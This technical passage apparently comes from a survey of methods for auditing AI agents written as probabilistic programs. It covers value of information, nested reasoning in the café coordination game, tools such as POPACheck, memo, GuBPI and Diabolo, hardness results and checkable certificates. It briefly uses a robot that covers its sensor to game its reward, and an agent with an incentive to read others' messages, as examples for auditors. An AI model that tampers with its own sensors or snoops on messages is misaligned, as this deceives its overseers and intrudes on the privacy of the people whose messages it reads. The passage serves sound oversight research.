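Knowing the weather in advance would raise the agent's expected utility by 4.5, from the umbrella program's MEU of −3.5 to its upper bound of 1. An agent that can buy forecasts, install sensors or read other people's messages has a reason to do so whenever the information would raise its expected utility on balance. An auditor can calculate this incentive even if the current program offers no such action.

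Margins are even more informative when the agent doesn't maximise strictly. An agent that weights each policy by e raised to its expected utility, as in Tolpin's method, would cover the robot's sensor with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.21)), or 55%. If the programmer multiplied all the rewards by 100, which looks like a change of units, the margin would be 21 and this agent would cover the sensor almost every time. A strict maximiser would make the same choice with either set of rewards.

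Dappl accepts only programs with one decision-maker, finitely many options and loops with a fixed bound. It also considers only policies without random choices. This doesn't lower the best expected utility a single agent can achieve, because mixing several policies never beats the best of them. Anyone else in the program has to be modelled as a coin flip with a fixed probability, which doesn't capture someone who adapts, such as a burglar who learns which rooms the alarm company leaves unlocked.

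## Exact analysis of agents that reason about other agents

A burglar who learns which rooms an alarm company leaves unlocked is reasoning about the company, and a careful company also reasons about the burglar. Programmers can express this with nested queries, in which a program solves one inference problem inside another. One agent's code simulates the other agent, who may in turn be simulating the first. Each agent's behavior then depends on many layers of simulation, which makes it even harder than usual to predict by reading the code.

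### The café game

The standard example is a coordination game. Alice and Bob have agreed to meet today but not at which of two cafés. They can't communicate, but each knows the other's preferences. The program below is adapted from Pontiggia, Bartocci and Chiari (2026), in *Model Checking Probabilistic Operator Precedence Automata*, with true standing for café 1:

```
def Alice():
    a = flip 0.55
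    b = query Bob()
    observe (a == b)
    return a

def Bob():
    b = flip 0.55
    if flip r:
        a = query Alice()
        observe (a == b)
    return b
```

Alice and Bob both slightly prefer café 1. Alice imagines a choice for herself, simulates Bob, and keeps only the runs in which they meet. Bob does the same with probability r, and otherwise ignores Alice and follows his own preference. The word `query` marks a separate inference problem. If an observation inside it fails, only that query restarts, and the surrounding program continues.

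If Bob always ignores Alice (r = 0), he goes to café 1 with probability 0.55. Alice's runs survive with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 at café 1 and 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 at café 2. She therefore picks café 1 with probability 0.3025/(0.3025 + 0.2025), or about 0.60.

Now let Bob think about Alice half the time (r = 0.5). Write a for the probability that Alice picks café 1, and b for the probability that Bob does. Alice's equation has the same form as before:

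a = 0.55b / (0.55b + 0.45(1 − b))

When Bob leans towards café 1, his run survives if he ignores Alice or if he simulates her and she is there too, which has probability 0.5 + 0.5a. When he leans towards café 2, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5(1 − a) = 1 − 0.5a. So

b = 0.55(0.5 + 0.5a) / (0.55(0.5 + 0.5a) + 0.45(1 − 0.5a))

The simulations can go arbitrarily deep, but two equations describe them all. Substituting b into Alice's equation and clearing the fractions gives 40a² + 162a − 121 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is a ≈ 0.644, which gives b ≈ 0.597. The exact value of a contains the square root of 11,401, so no fraction or finite decimal can express it. In larger programs, each distinct query likewise contributes a few unknowns, and unbounded recursion becomes a system of polynomial equations.

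Alice and Bob use planning as inference, so they have the optimism described in the last section. Alice always meets Bob in her surviving runs, but if both actually draw their cafés with probabilities 0.644 and 0.597, they meet only 53% of the time. They would always meet if both simply went to the café they slightly prefer.

### Solving each query once

The café program has infinitely many paths, so listing them all is impossible. Even with a depth limit, the work can grow exponentially as the limit rises. If each agent runs two simulations of the next one, 20 levels require about a million simulations at the bottom. But most of these simulations are identical, and a program that stores the answer to each distinct query needs to solve only one query per level.

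Dynamic programming caches answers for reuse, but ordinary caching fails when a query depends on itself, as when Alice's answer requires Bob's, which requires Alice's. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2012) handles this case with a factored sum-product network. The network resembles SPPL's graphs of sums and products, but it also has reference nodes, which stand for the answer to a query elsewhere in the graph. Because references can form loops, the algorithm treats the graph as a system of equations, groups the equations that depend on each other, and solves the groups in order.

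One of its methods is fixed-point iteration, which works like value iteration. For the café game with r = 0.5, the iteration starts with a Bob who ignores Alice, so b = 0.55. Putting this into Alice's equation gives 0.599, and putting that into Bob's gives 0.582. Repeating these steps gives 0.599, 0.630, 0.640, 0.643 and 0.644 for Alice. Each of these values is also the exact answer for a version of the game with a depth limit, so an auditor can see that deeper reasoning soon makes little difference here.

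The depth limit, which a programmer added to save time, affects Alice's choice much more if Bob always reasons about her until the limit is reached. Each extra level of reasoning then multiplies the odds of café 1 by 0.55/0.45. With ten nested agents, counting Alice at the top, she picks café 1 with probability 0.88. With twenty, the probability is 0.98.

Stuhlmüller and Goodman tested the algorithm on a model of how people interpret the word "some", in which a listener reasons about a speaker who reasons about the listener. Its running time grew linearly with the depth of reasoning, while the expected time for sampling methods grew exponentially. Their hardest example was the puzzle of the blue-eyed islanders. Nobody on the island knows their own eye colour, and anyone who works it out must leave. A visitor announces that at least one islander has blue eyes. If only one did, that person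 would see no other blue eyes and leave on the first day. If two did, each would see the other stay on the first day, and both would leave on the second. By the same reasoning, four would all leave on the fourth day.

In the program, every islander reasons each day about everybody else's reasoning on the day before. The algorithm merges the calculations of all the islanders with the same eye colour, since they are in the same position. In a version with some randomness and four blue-eyed islanders, it calculated that all four would very likely leave on the fourth day. Sampling could not handle even four islanders. But this is close to a toy problem, and the merging works only because the islanders are interchangeable. It would probably help an auditor much less if the four agents had different goals and sensors.

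### Exact nested inference with λPSI

λPSI, which Gehr and colleagues presented in 2020, extends PSI's symbolic engine to nested inference. They describe it as the first exact system to combine nested queries, functions that take other functions as inputs, and both discrete and continuous variables. Its applications range from rational agents to information theory, and many of them could previously only be approximated.

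According to *PSI Solver*, a λPSI program can call `infer` on a piece of code to get the exact distribution of its results, and use that distribution like any other value. The program can draw from the distribution with `sample` or take its average with `expectation`. In the café game, Alice could use `sample` to simulate Bob, as above, or `expectation` to compare her chances of meeting him at each café (0.55 and 0.45 if he ignores her) and go to the better one. The programmer can therefore write an agent that maximises expected utility instead of one that conditions on success.

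Alice's beliefs about Bob can also be continuous. Suppose she knows nothing about his taste, so his probability of choosing café 1 could be anything between 0 and 1, and she has seen him there once. The inner query gives a probability of 2/3 that he goes there again. Conditioning on a meeting then gives Alice a probability of exactly 22/31, or about 0.71, of choosing café 1.

Like PSI, λPSI needs a fixed bound on every loop, so it suits agents that look a set number of steps ahead. Tracking the probability that an assertion fails is very slow in programs with nested inference. The documentation suggests switching this tracking off, but the results are then undefined if an error can occur, and auditors often want to know whether one can.

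### Programs with a stack

A probabilistic pushdown automaton is a useful model of recursion without a depth limit. It is a Markov chain with a stack, a list whose items can be added or removed only at the top. Calling a function adds the location to return to, and returning removes it. The stack can grow without limit, so the system has infinitely many configurations even though every variable has finitely many values.

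Pontiggia and colleagues add a rule for nested queries. When an observation fails, the automaton removes notes until it reaches the one that marks the start of the current query, and runs that query again. This is rejection sampling, but the tool calculates its result without doing any sampling. Let a₁ be the probability that Alice's query finishes and returns café 1, and define a₂, b₁ and b₂ in the same way. Then

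a₁ = 0.55b₁ + (0.55b₂ + 0.45b₁)a₁

Either Alice leans towards café 1 and the simulated Bob agrees, or they disagree and she starts again. The equations contain products of unknowns, unlike the linear equations of an ordinary Markov chain, because a run has to finish Bob's query and then another attempt at Alice's.

Such a system can have several solutions, and the correct one is the smallest non-negative solution. If Bob always thinks about Alice (r = 1), the equations hold when both always choose café 1 and when both always choose café 2. They also hold when every unknown is zero. This is the correct solution because every simulation waits for another, so the program never returns.

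A milder form of this problem affects the game with r = 0.5. The smallest solution is a₁ = 0.434 and a₂ = 0.254, which add up to 0.688. A computer that played the game by rejection sampling would never finish 31% of the time, because failed attempts start new simulations faster than old ones end. Alice picks café 1 in 63.1% of the runs that do finish, compared with 64.4% under the earlier equations, which rescaled each query's answer as if the query always finished. Both figures are exact, but for different interpretations of the same code, so an auditor needs to know which interpretation the agent's software follows.

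### What POPACheck can check

In *POPACheck*, Pontiggia, Bartocci and Chiari (2025) present a model checker based on this theory. Their version of the café game picks r at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with 0 twice as likely as each of the others. They chose this range so that the game ends with probability 1, since it can run forever once r exceeds about 0.41. Alice's probability of choosing café 1 rises from 0.599 at r = 0 to 0.630 at r = 0.4, and the tool returns the average over r, 0.610.

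The solutions can be irrational, so POPACheck uses optimistic value iteration to compute lower and upper bounds as close together as the user wants.

The tool can also answer questions about the reasoning on the way to a decision. One property in the evaluation is roughly

```
always (Alice is called and r >= 0.4  =>  this call does not end in a failed observation)
```

In other words, when Bob is at his most thoughtful, no simulated Alice has to start again because of a disagreement. A call to Alice may contain many further calls to her, each with its own observations, but the formula concerns only the observation that ends the outer call. Checking it therefore requires matching calls with their ends, which standard temporal logic can't do at unlimited depth. POPACheck uses a richer logic with an operator that jumps from a call to its end and skips everything inside.

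The property holds with probability 0.895, mostly because it is true by default when r is below 0.4, which happens in five runs out of six. Those runs contribute 0.833. The remaining 0.062 comes from the other sixth of runs, where r is 0.4 and the property holds only about 37% of the time. An auditor who wants that percentage has to fix r at 0.4 before running the check.

Another example is a game of tic-tac-toe in which each player simulates the other's next turns. POPACheck showed that, with probability 1, no player expects the opponent to take a particular square when that square is already full. An auditor could check a property like this to find an agent with a false belief about what others can do, even if the mistake never shows in its own moves.

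The third program models a virus outbreak. The sizes and the times for the first stage of the analysis, in which the tool needs upper limits on the probability that each call ends, were as follows:

| Program | Automaton states | Equations | Equations in loops | Optimistic value iteration | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café game | 311 | 1,230 | 266 | 0.03 s | over 1 hour |
| Tic-tac-toe | 1,780 | 3,443 | 248 | 0.01 s | 0.02 s |
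| Virus | 427 | 21,211 | 5,962 | 0.38 s | over 1 hour |

Z3, the solver that Caesar uses, failed on a group of 52 equations from the café game that the numerical method solved almost immediately. The properties make the analysis computationally demanding, because the tool has to combine the program with an automaton for the formula, and that automaton can grow exponentially with the formula's length. For one property of the café game, the number of equations grew from 1,230 to 893,000.

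Checking whether a property holds with probability 1 takes less time than computing its probability. For the café game, seven of the eight yes-or-no checks took less than a second and a half, and the other took 26 seconds. The slowest check on tic-tac-toe took more than six minutes. For the virus program, POPACheck had not found the probabilities of two properties after an hour. Pontiggia and colleagues conclude that the tool can handle a few million equations. That is enough for two agents with a few choices each, but the café game is a small example, with only two yes-or-no preferences and a five-valued r.

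POPACheck accepts only discrete variables with finite ranges and requires every choice to have a probability. It can therefore analyse a burglar who reasons about the alarm company in a specified way, but it cannot find the worst outcome that any burglar could cause.

### A comparison with WebPPL

*Exact Inference for Nested Discrete Probabilistic Programs*, by Pontiggia, Bartocci and Chiari, compares an early version of the tool with WebPPL, a widely used language that supports nested queries. The two test problems were the café game and a problem in which several agents make a series of decisions. The tool solved each in under a second with 80 megabytes of memory.

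WebPPL's enumeration method ran out of memory on both the café game and the decision problem, with a limit of 16 gigabytes. It was bound to fail on the café game, which has infinitely many paths, but could in principle have worked on the decision problem, which has finitely many. WebPPL's rejection sampling also ran out of memory on the decision problem, and in seven of eleven attempts on the café game. In the other four, it estimated the probability of Alice's first choice of café at 0.59, 0.62, 0.61 and 0.52, compared with the exact value of 0.610.

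The scatter in those answers is weaker evidence than it looks. WebPPL was using its default of 100 samples per query, and with 100 independent samples an estimate near 0.61 has a standard error of 0.05. A result of 0.52 is therefore unlikely but not surprising, and more samples should narrow the spread. The memory failures are more serious, because more samples would make them worse. At 100 samples per query, simulating Bob's reasoning about Alice requires 100 simulations of her, each of which requires 100 simulations of him. The comparison also omits the 2012 dynamic programming method, which was designed for this kind of program.

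### memo: tables on a graphics processor

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*, take a more direct approach with memo, a language for models of people who think about each other. It enumerates every combination of values, but stores them in large arrays that a graphics processor can work through in parallel. In a notation close to memo's, Alice's part of the café game is:

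```
alice: thinks[ bob: chooses(b in Cafes, wpp=lean(b)) ]
alice: chooses(a in Cafes, wpp=lean(a) * Pr[a == bob.b])
```

The abbreviation `wpp` means "with probability proportional to" (COSMOS Summer School tutorial). Everything inside `thinks[...]` exists only in Alice's mind.

That separation prevents a common bug. In an ordinary language, a programmer can easily use Bob's real choice where Alice should be using her guess about it. Alice can then read Bob's mind, like the Alice in the last section whose algorithm let her avoid Bob every time. MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds* reports that memo checks for such violations and rejects the program with an error message. For an auditor, this check may be as valuable as the speed, because without it an exact tool would compute exact results for an agent that can read minds.

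According to memo's documentation, some models ran at least 3,000 times faster after researchers rewrote them in memo, and some became three times shorter. These are best cases rather than averages, and part of the speedup comes from the hardware. Memo's release page gives a more telling comparison, in which a 15-line memo solver for partially observable MDPs runs as fast as a hand-optimised solver of 200 lines.

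In memo, as in Dice, every variable must have finitely many values, so a programmer has to divide continuous quantities into steps and restrict an endless list of hypotheses to, say, the million shortest. The tables can also grow exponentially with the number of variables, and modeling another agent usually adds variables. memo skips dimensions that don't affect the result, which helps when agents know little about each other.

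Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, report that several laboratories now use memo, mostly to model how people think. These researchers often need to fit a model's parameters to observed choices, which memo can do by gradient descent. An auditor could try the same with an agent whose code is secret. But quite different reasoning can produce similar behaviour. For example, Alice's probability of choosing café 1 is 0.599 if she thinks Bob ignores her and 0.630 if she thinks he considers her 40% of the time. An auditor would need roughly a thousand observed choices to distinguish these two cases.

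### Why sampling can settle on the wrong answer

Sampling errors in nested queries may not average out as they do in ordinary sampling, because the outer query often applies a nonlinear function to the inner query's estimate.

Suppose Bob ignores Alice, and she estimates his probability of going to café 1 from n simulations, then uses the estimate in her equation for a to choose a café. With a single simulation, the estimate is 1 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise. Her equation leaves both values unchanged, so on average she chooses café 1 with probability 0.55 instead of the correct 0.599. An auditor who repeats this experiment a million times will get a precise estimate of 0.55, but the repetition won't correct the error.

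| Simulations of Bob per decision | Alice's average probability of café 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.575 |
| 10 | 0.594 |
| no limit | 0.599 |

The bias here is about 0.05/n, where n is the number of simulations inside each repetition of the outer query, so adding repetitions doesn't reduce it. To get both the bias and the random error down to 0.001, the auditor needs about 50 simulations of Bob for each of 240,000 decisions by Alice, or 12 million in total. If Bob also simulates somebody, that total has to be multiplied again.

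*On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) shows that, in general, when one query samples from the posterior of another, the result converges to the right answer only if the work on each inner query increases with the number of times the program calls it. Probabilistic programming systems at the time did not do this. Rainforth's *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* (2018) adds that earlier work had wrongly assumed that the usual guarantees carried over to nested queries. Rainforth finds that existing systems correctly handle programs that use an inner query only to weight the outer run by how probable the inner observations are, since an unbiased estimate of that weight is enough. Van de Meent and colleagues raised the same problem with sampling from inner posteriors, and warned that an ill-defined inner query can leave the outer model undefined.

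Agents that choose the best option are even more sensitive to sampling error. If Alice always goes to the café where Bob is more likely to be, she should always choose café 1. But if she decides by simulating him 101 times and going with the majority, she picks café 2 about 16% of the time. An exact tool avoids this error, although a deployed agent that plans with 101 simulations will still make it.

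### When an inner query makes no difference

Removing inner queries to simplify a program before auditing it can change the program's result, even though those queries take a lot of computation to analyse. Zhang and Amin (2022) give an example in *Reasoning about “Reasoning about Reasoning”*. In it, y is a fair coin, x is true with probability 0.2, and the program observes that x equals y. Without a nested query, this observation changes the probability that y is true from 0.5 to 0.2. If x and the observation are inside a query, the probability stays at 0.5, because the query takes y as given and rescales its own probabilities to sum to 1, so the observation does not affect y outside the query.

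Zhang and Amin prove that replacing every inner query with a plain function call doesn't change the results of the café game, the example researchers had long used to introduce nested queries. This is because neither agent passes any information to the other, so each level only multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, and it doesn't matter when the rescaling happens. In their version, Alice prefers café A with probability 0.8, Bob with probability 0.45, and both always think about each other until a depth limit. Alice chooses café A with probability 0.77 at depth 1 and above 0.9999 at depth 8, and both numbers are the same with plain function calls.

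The result depends on details that look minor. With the forgetful Bob from the start of this section and r = 0.5, replacing the inner queries with plain calls lowers Alice's probability of choosing café 1 from 0.644 to 0.613. With plain calls, a failure while Bob is thinking about Alice makes the whole run fail. Runs in which he forgets her can't fail at that point, so they are overrepresented among the runs that remain.

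Zhang and Amin's method can prove that two pieces of code are interchangeable inside any larger program, including programs with continuous variables and unlimited recursion. They checked the underlying theory in Coq, a proof assistant. They apply the method to two route-planning robots whose programs differ only in whether some code is inside or outside a nested query. The robots find equally good routes, but WebPPL takes much longer on one program than on the other. Once the two are proved equivalent, an auditor can analyse the faster program and apply the result to the slower one.

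## Why exact answers become too costly and what replaces them

An auditor with a slow program can sometimes analyse an equivalent fast one, as with the two route-planning robots in the last section, but no general method finds a fast version of every program. Some questions about probabilistic programs are among the hardest in computer science, and others have no algorithm. An auditor can still prove useful things about such programs without finding the exact answer. For example, to show that a system meets a 1% safety limit, the auditor only needs to prove that the true figure is below 1%.

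### Inference as counting

This program flips three fair coins and returns the value of a Boolean formula:

```
a = flip 0.5
b = flip 0.5
c = flip 0.5
return (a or b) and (not a or c)
```

Four of the eight combinations make the formula true, so the program returns true with probability 4/8. For any formula with n variables translated this way, multiplying the program's probability by 2^n gives the number of assignments that make the formula true. A tool that computed this probability quickly for every program could therefore count these assignments quickly for every formula. Counting problems of this kind form a class called #P ("sharp P"), and exact inference is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in that class. Cho and colleagues note that this holds even if all the random variables are Boolean.

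Nobody knows a fast way to find even one solution of an arbitrary formula, and counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. If a formula contains only "and" and "or", setting every variable to true solves it. But *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (Roth, 1993) proves that counting the solutions of such formulas is intractable in general.

Approximation makes some questions easy and leaves others as hard as before. Suppose a program assigns 40 Boolean variables uniformly at random and returns true if they satisfy a formula that has either one solution or none. The program returns true with probability of about one in a trillion if the solution exists and zero if it doesn't. An auditor can show that this probability is below 1% by running the program a few hundred times, but showing that the program can never return true, or estimating the probability to within a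 factor of two, requires finding out whether the solution exists.

Observations can make even a rough answer hard to compute. Let d be true only if 80 further coins all land heads, and condition the program on either the formula or d being true. If the formula has no solution, d must be true, so its posterior probability is 1. If the formula has even one solution, the posterior probability of d is below one in a trillion. An estimate off by 0.4 would still distinguish these cases, so producing one is as hard as deciding whether the formula has a solution. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* shows that several other relaxed versions of the counting problem are not easier, although researchers had expected them to be.

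Finding the best action requires a search as well as counting. Suppose an agent sets some of the formula's variables with `choose`, chance sets the rest, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if the formula is true. The MEU is then the highest probability of success the agent can achieve by setting its variables. Computing it is NP^PP-hard. PP is the class of problems of deciding whether more than half of all coin-flip outcomes lead to a given result, and NP^PP contains the search problems whose solutions can be checked quickly given instant answers to such questions. Cho and colleagues point out that finding the best policy would still be NP-hard even with those answers.

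### Questions that no algorithm can answer

The programs above always stop. Once programs can loop forever, some questions about them can't be answered by any algorithm, however slow. The classic example is the halting problem, which asks whether an ordinary program ever stops. If a program does stop, running it will eventually show that, but there is no general rule for when to give up on one that is still running.

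The usual question about a probabilistic program is whether it stops with probability 1, and running it longer can't confirm or rule this out. If a program has stopped with probability 0.999 after a million steps, the remaining 0.001 may gradually shrink to zero, or some of it may remain forever. Stopping with probability 1 means that *for every* level below 1 *there is* a number of steps after which the probability of having stopped exceeds that level, whereas halting for an ordinary program requires only that *there is* a number of steps after which it has stopped. *Analyzing Expected Outcomes and Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs is Hard* (2014) classifies such questions by the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks them by how often "for every" and "there is" alternate.

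Kaminski and Katoen proved in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) that deciding whether a program terminates with probability 1 is one level above the halting problem and as hard as any problem on that level. Even a device that solved the halting problem could not decide it. Deciding whether a program's average running time is finite for every input is one level higher still. Kaminski and Katoen returned to the subject with Matheja in a 2019 journal article. Schröer and colleagues conclude that no verifier can work for all probabilistic programs, so Caesar will always answer "unknown" for some of them.

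Agents that can't see the whole state raise a similar problem. In 1999, Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no algorithm can decide whether such an agent, with unlimited time to act, has a plan that succeeds with more than a given probability. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that this holds even for an agent with no sensors, whose plan is a list of actions. The proof treats the list as a text and the hidden state as a probabilistic automaton, a machine that reads a text symbol by symbol, changes state at random, and accepts or rejects at the end. Researchers already knew that no algorithm can decide whether such a machine accepts at least one text with more than a given probability.

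A computer can still try every list of one action, then every list of two, and so on. If some list causes harm with a probability above 1%, this search will find it. An auditor can therefore use the search to refute the claim that no policy is that dangerous, but never to prove it.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* also states that even near-optimal plans are impossible to compute when rewards lose value over time. That seems too pessimistic if the reward for a single step has a known maximum. With a discount of 5% per step, everything after the first 200 steps is worth less than 0.01% of the largest possible total, so a best plan for 200 steps is near-optimal. Such a plan can be computed, though slowly.

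### Structure that makes programs easy

A hardness result shows that every general method will be slow on some programs, but not which ones. Conditional independence helped Dice solve the huge Munin network in two seconds. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* explains that exact algorithms benefit most from conditional independence on networks with few connections.

Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. An algorithm can compute a probability by removing the variables one at a time. Each removal combines all the tables that mention the variable into a new table over its neighbours, and those neighbours then become neighbours of one another. The treewidth is the largest number of neighbours any variable has when it is removed, under the order that makes this number smallest. With Boolean variables and a treewidth of w, no table needs more than 2^(w+1) entries.

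Suppose a program models 100 rooms in a row, each either clean or dirty, and each room's state depends only on the room before it. The treewidth is 1, so the largest table has four entries, although the rooms have 2^100 possible states. If the rooms form a 10 × 10 grid and each affects its neighbours, the treewidth is 10 and the largest table has 2,048 entries. For a 100 × 100 grid, the largest table would have 2^101 entries.

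Small changes to a program can have a large effect on treewidth. Adding rain that affects every room raises it by only 1, but adding an alarm that depends directly on all 100 rooms in the row raises it from 1 to 100, because the alarm's table has to include all of them. If the programmer instead updates a Boolean called "any dirt so far" after each room, the treewidth is only 2 and the result is the same. As a partial converse, researchers have proved that, under a standard assumption about hard problems, no method is fast on networks of large treewidth if their probabilities can be arbitrary numbers.

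For agents, the difficulty depends mainly on what they can see and how long they act. Agents that see the full state are easy to analyze, even with no time limit. If part of the state is hidden but the number of steps is modest, an algorithm can solve the problem but may take exponential time. Limiting the agent's memory can also make an undecidable question decidable. According to *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024), an algorithm can decide whether policies with a small memory can bring the probability of reaching a goal as close to 1 as desired. This problem is NP-complete, so it is hard in the worst case, but existing solvers handle many large NP-complete problems.

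### Enclosing the answer between two numbers

When a tool can't compute the exact probability, it may still be able to compute lower and upper bounds that provably enclose it. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) does this with a tool called GuBPI, which runs a program on intervals instead of single numbers.

Suppose the cleaning robot returns to its dock in two stages. Each takes between 0 and 10 minutes, with all times equally likely, and the battery lasts 18 minutes. SPPL and SLICE can't add the two random times. The interval method cuts each stage into one-minute slices, which gives 100 equally likely combinations. If both stages take 9 to 10 minutes, the total is at least 18 and the battery runs out. If one takes 8 to 9 minutes and the other 9 to 10, the total is between 17 and 19, so the battery may run out.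 There are two such combinations, and the remaining 97 are safe. The probability of a flat battery is therefore at least 1/100 and at most 3/100. Thinner slices bring the limits closer together:

| Slice | Combinations | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 30 seconds | 400 | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 6 seconds | 10,000 | 1.9% | 2.1% |

The exact probability is 2%. An auditor can prove "at most 3%" with the coarsest slices and refute "at most 1%" with the next finer ones. "At most 2%" is true, but this method will never prove it, because the upper bound approaches 2% without reaching it. Guaranteed bounds work best when the claimed limit is not too close to the exact probability.

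The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of random values. A trip with ten stages and ten slices for each stage would have ten billion combinations. Beutner and colleagues reduce the work for simple arithmetic by slicing the sums rather than the individual values, but they acknowledge that GuBPI generally performs poorly on programs that draw many random numbers.

GuBPI can also handle unlimited recursion. At a chosen depth, it replaces the rest of the calculation with the range of results that could still follow. The hardest example concerns a lost pedestrian who starts somewhere within 3 kilometres of home and walks random distances back and forth until he arrives. His slightly inaccurate step counter shows 1.1 kilometres. Two standard sampling methods gave clearly different answers about where he started. In 84 minutes, GuBPI computed bounds that ruled out the answer from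 Pyro, a widely used system. A statistical test of Pyro's sampler ran for more than 30 hours and was inconclusive. Pyro's error apparently came from an undocumented assumption that every run draws the same number of random values.

*Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (Zaiser, Murawski and Ong, 2024) presents a much faster method for programs without continuous values. In its main example, someone throws a die until it shows 6, and the task is to find the average number of throws given that every throw was even. Most people imagine a die with only the faces 2, 4 and 6, which gives an answer of 3. The correct answer is 1.5, because long sequences are much less likely to contain no odd number. Only 27% of participants in an online survey got it right.

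Each throw ends the game with probability 1/6, continues it with probability 1/3, and violates the observation with probability 1/2. After two throws, the program has finished in one throw with probability 1/6, finished in two with probability 1/18, and failed the observation with probability 2/3. The remaining 1/9 is still in the loop and could end up anywhere. To bound the posterior probability that one throw was enough, the method assigns this remainder in the worst possible way:

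- lower limit: (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/18 + 1/9) = 1/2
- upper limit: (1/6 + 1/9) / (1/6 + 1/18) = 5/4

An upper limit above 1 is useless for a probability, but the remainder shrinks by a factor of three with every throw. After ten throws, the limits are 0.6666 and 0.6668, and the exact answer is 2/3. An auditor who only has to show that games of more than five throws have a posterior probability of at most 1% can stop after six throws, when the upper limit is 0.83%, about twice the true value of 0.41%.

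This method can't give an upper limit for an average, because even a tiny remainder could contain games with billions of throws. So Zaiser and colleagues developed a second method, which looks for a fixed factor by which the remaining probability shrinks on each pass. If it finds one, very long runs are so rare that they can add only a limited amount to the average. Their tool, Diabolo, found such bounds for 37 of 43 test programs without hints from the user. Five of the others have no such bound, and one ran out of time.

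The width of published bounds varies enormously:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit | Time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probability in a tug-of-war game | 0.6134 | 0.6135 | 0.7 s | Beutner and colleagues |
| A probability in Herman's protocol with three computers | 0.3749 | 0.3751 | 124 s | Beutner and colleagues |
| Average throws in the die puzzle | 1.499 | 1.501 | 0.15 s | Zaiser and colleagues |
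| Average draws to collect five different coupons | 11.41 | 11.56 | 48 s | Zaiser and colleagues |
| Average for a two-dimensional random walk | 7.394 | 100.4 | 80 s | Zaiser and colleagues |
| Average for a three-dimensional random walk | 9.443 | 685,000 | 290 s | Zaiser and colleagues |

The upper bounds for the random walks are poor because the probability of a very long walk falls slowly with its length. But a loose bound can be good enough for an audit. In a version of the packet retransmission protocol, one quantity has an exact average of about 0.5 in a billion, and Diabolo proved in 0.6 seconds that it is below 1.5 in a billion. That bound is about three times the exact value, but an auditor who relied on sampling would need billions of runs to see the event once.

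Bounds can also predict an agent's choice. If a tool can show only that cleaning is worth between 0.70 and 0.80 and that covering the sensor is worth between 0.90 and 1, the auditor knows that a maximising robot will cover the sensor. The exact values would matter only if the intervals overlapped.

### Simplifying a model and splitting it up

Most simplifications, or abstractions, lose information, unlike the rewriting that Wu and colleagues proved exact for SLICE. Abstractions that lose information are still useful for an audit if every error makes the simplified system look worse than the real one.

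Suppose the battery-powered robot meets a thousand kinds of dirt, and scrubbing works with a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the kind. A full model would need a separate set of states for each kind. A simpler model has one kind of dirt and lets an imaginary opponent pick any probability in that range at each attempt. If the robot always recharges when its battery is low, the opponent's most damaging choice is always 0.5, which gives a 9.1% probability that the battery goes flat. If every attempt worked with probability 0.7, the figure would be 4.1%. The simpler model is therefore enough to prove that the probability is at most 10% for any mixture of dirt. It isn't enough to prove or refute a bound of 5%, because the answer depends on which kinds of dirt the robot meets. To settle that, the auditor has to put some of the detail back into the model.

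Decomposition splits a system into parts, analyzes each part separately, and combines the results. The simplest rule for combining them is that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. If an auditor proves for each of 20 rooms that the robot damages something there with probability at most 0.05%, then the probability that it damages something in at least one room is at most 1%. This holds even if the failures depend on one another, so the auditor never needs a model of all 20 rooms at once.

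Parts that run one after another need more care, because the first determines the state in which the second starts. Suppose a robot gets stuck on the way to a room with probability at most 0.4%. Cleaning then fails with probability at most 0.3% if the battery is charged, but up to 20% if it is low. An auditor who assumes the worst starting state gets an upper bound of 20.4% on the total probability of failure. If a separate analysis of the journey shows that it leaves the battery low at most 1% of the time, the bound falls to 0.4% + 0.3% + 1% × 20% = 0.9%. The analysis of each part can stay small, but the auditor has to work out which facts about one part are needed to analyze the next.

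### Certificates that a small program can check

A tool designed to compute guaranteed bounds can still contain mistakes. When Beutner and colleagues compared GuBPI with an older bounding tool, the two gave contradictory bounds on several questions. In one case, the older tool put a probability between 55% and 57%, while GuBPI put it between 0.03% and 0.04%. A simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI.

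*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how to use a model checker without having to trust it. The model checker produces a certificate along with its answer, and a much simpler program checks the certificate. This protects the auditor against bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors and faults in third-party software.

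The certificate for an upper limit is a list of numbers, one per state, that passes the same check as a guess in optimistic value iteration. The earlier guess for the robot with the battery, 0.92 (charged) and 0.83 (low), is one example. A safety audit usually needs this kind of certificate because it shows that the probability of failure stays below a limit under every policy.

A lower limit needs extra evidence, because circular claims can pass the same check. Suppose somebody claims that the room always ends up clean and assigns the value 1 to every state, including the flat battery. A flat battery stays flat, so the check compares its value only with itself and accepts it, and the other two values then pass as well. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second list that gives each state's distance from the goal. The distance is 1 for a charged battery and 2 for a low one, because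 the robot has to recharge it first. A flat battery can never lead to a clean room, so its distance is infinite and its value must be 0. The other two states then pass the check with values of 0.90 and 0.81. Together, the two certificates prove that the highest probability of a clean room from a full charge is between 0.90 and 0.92.

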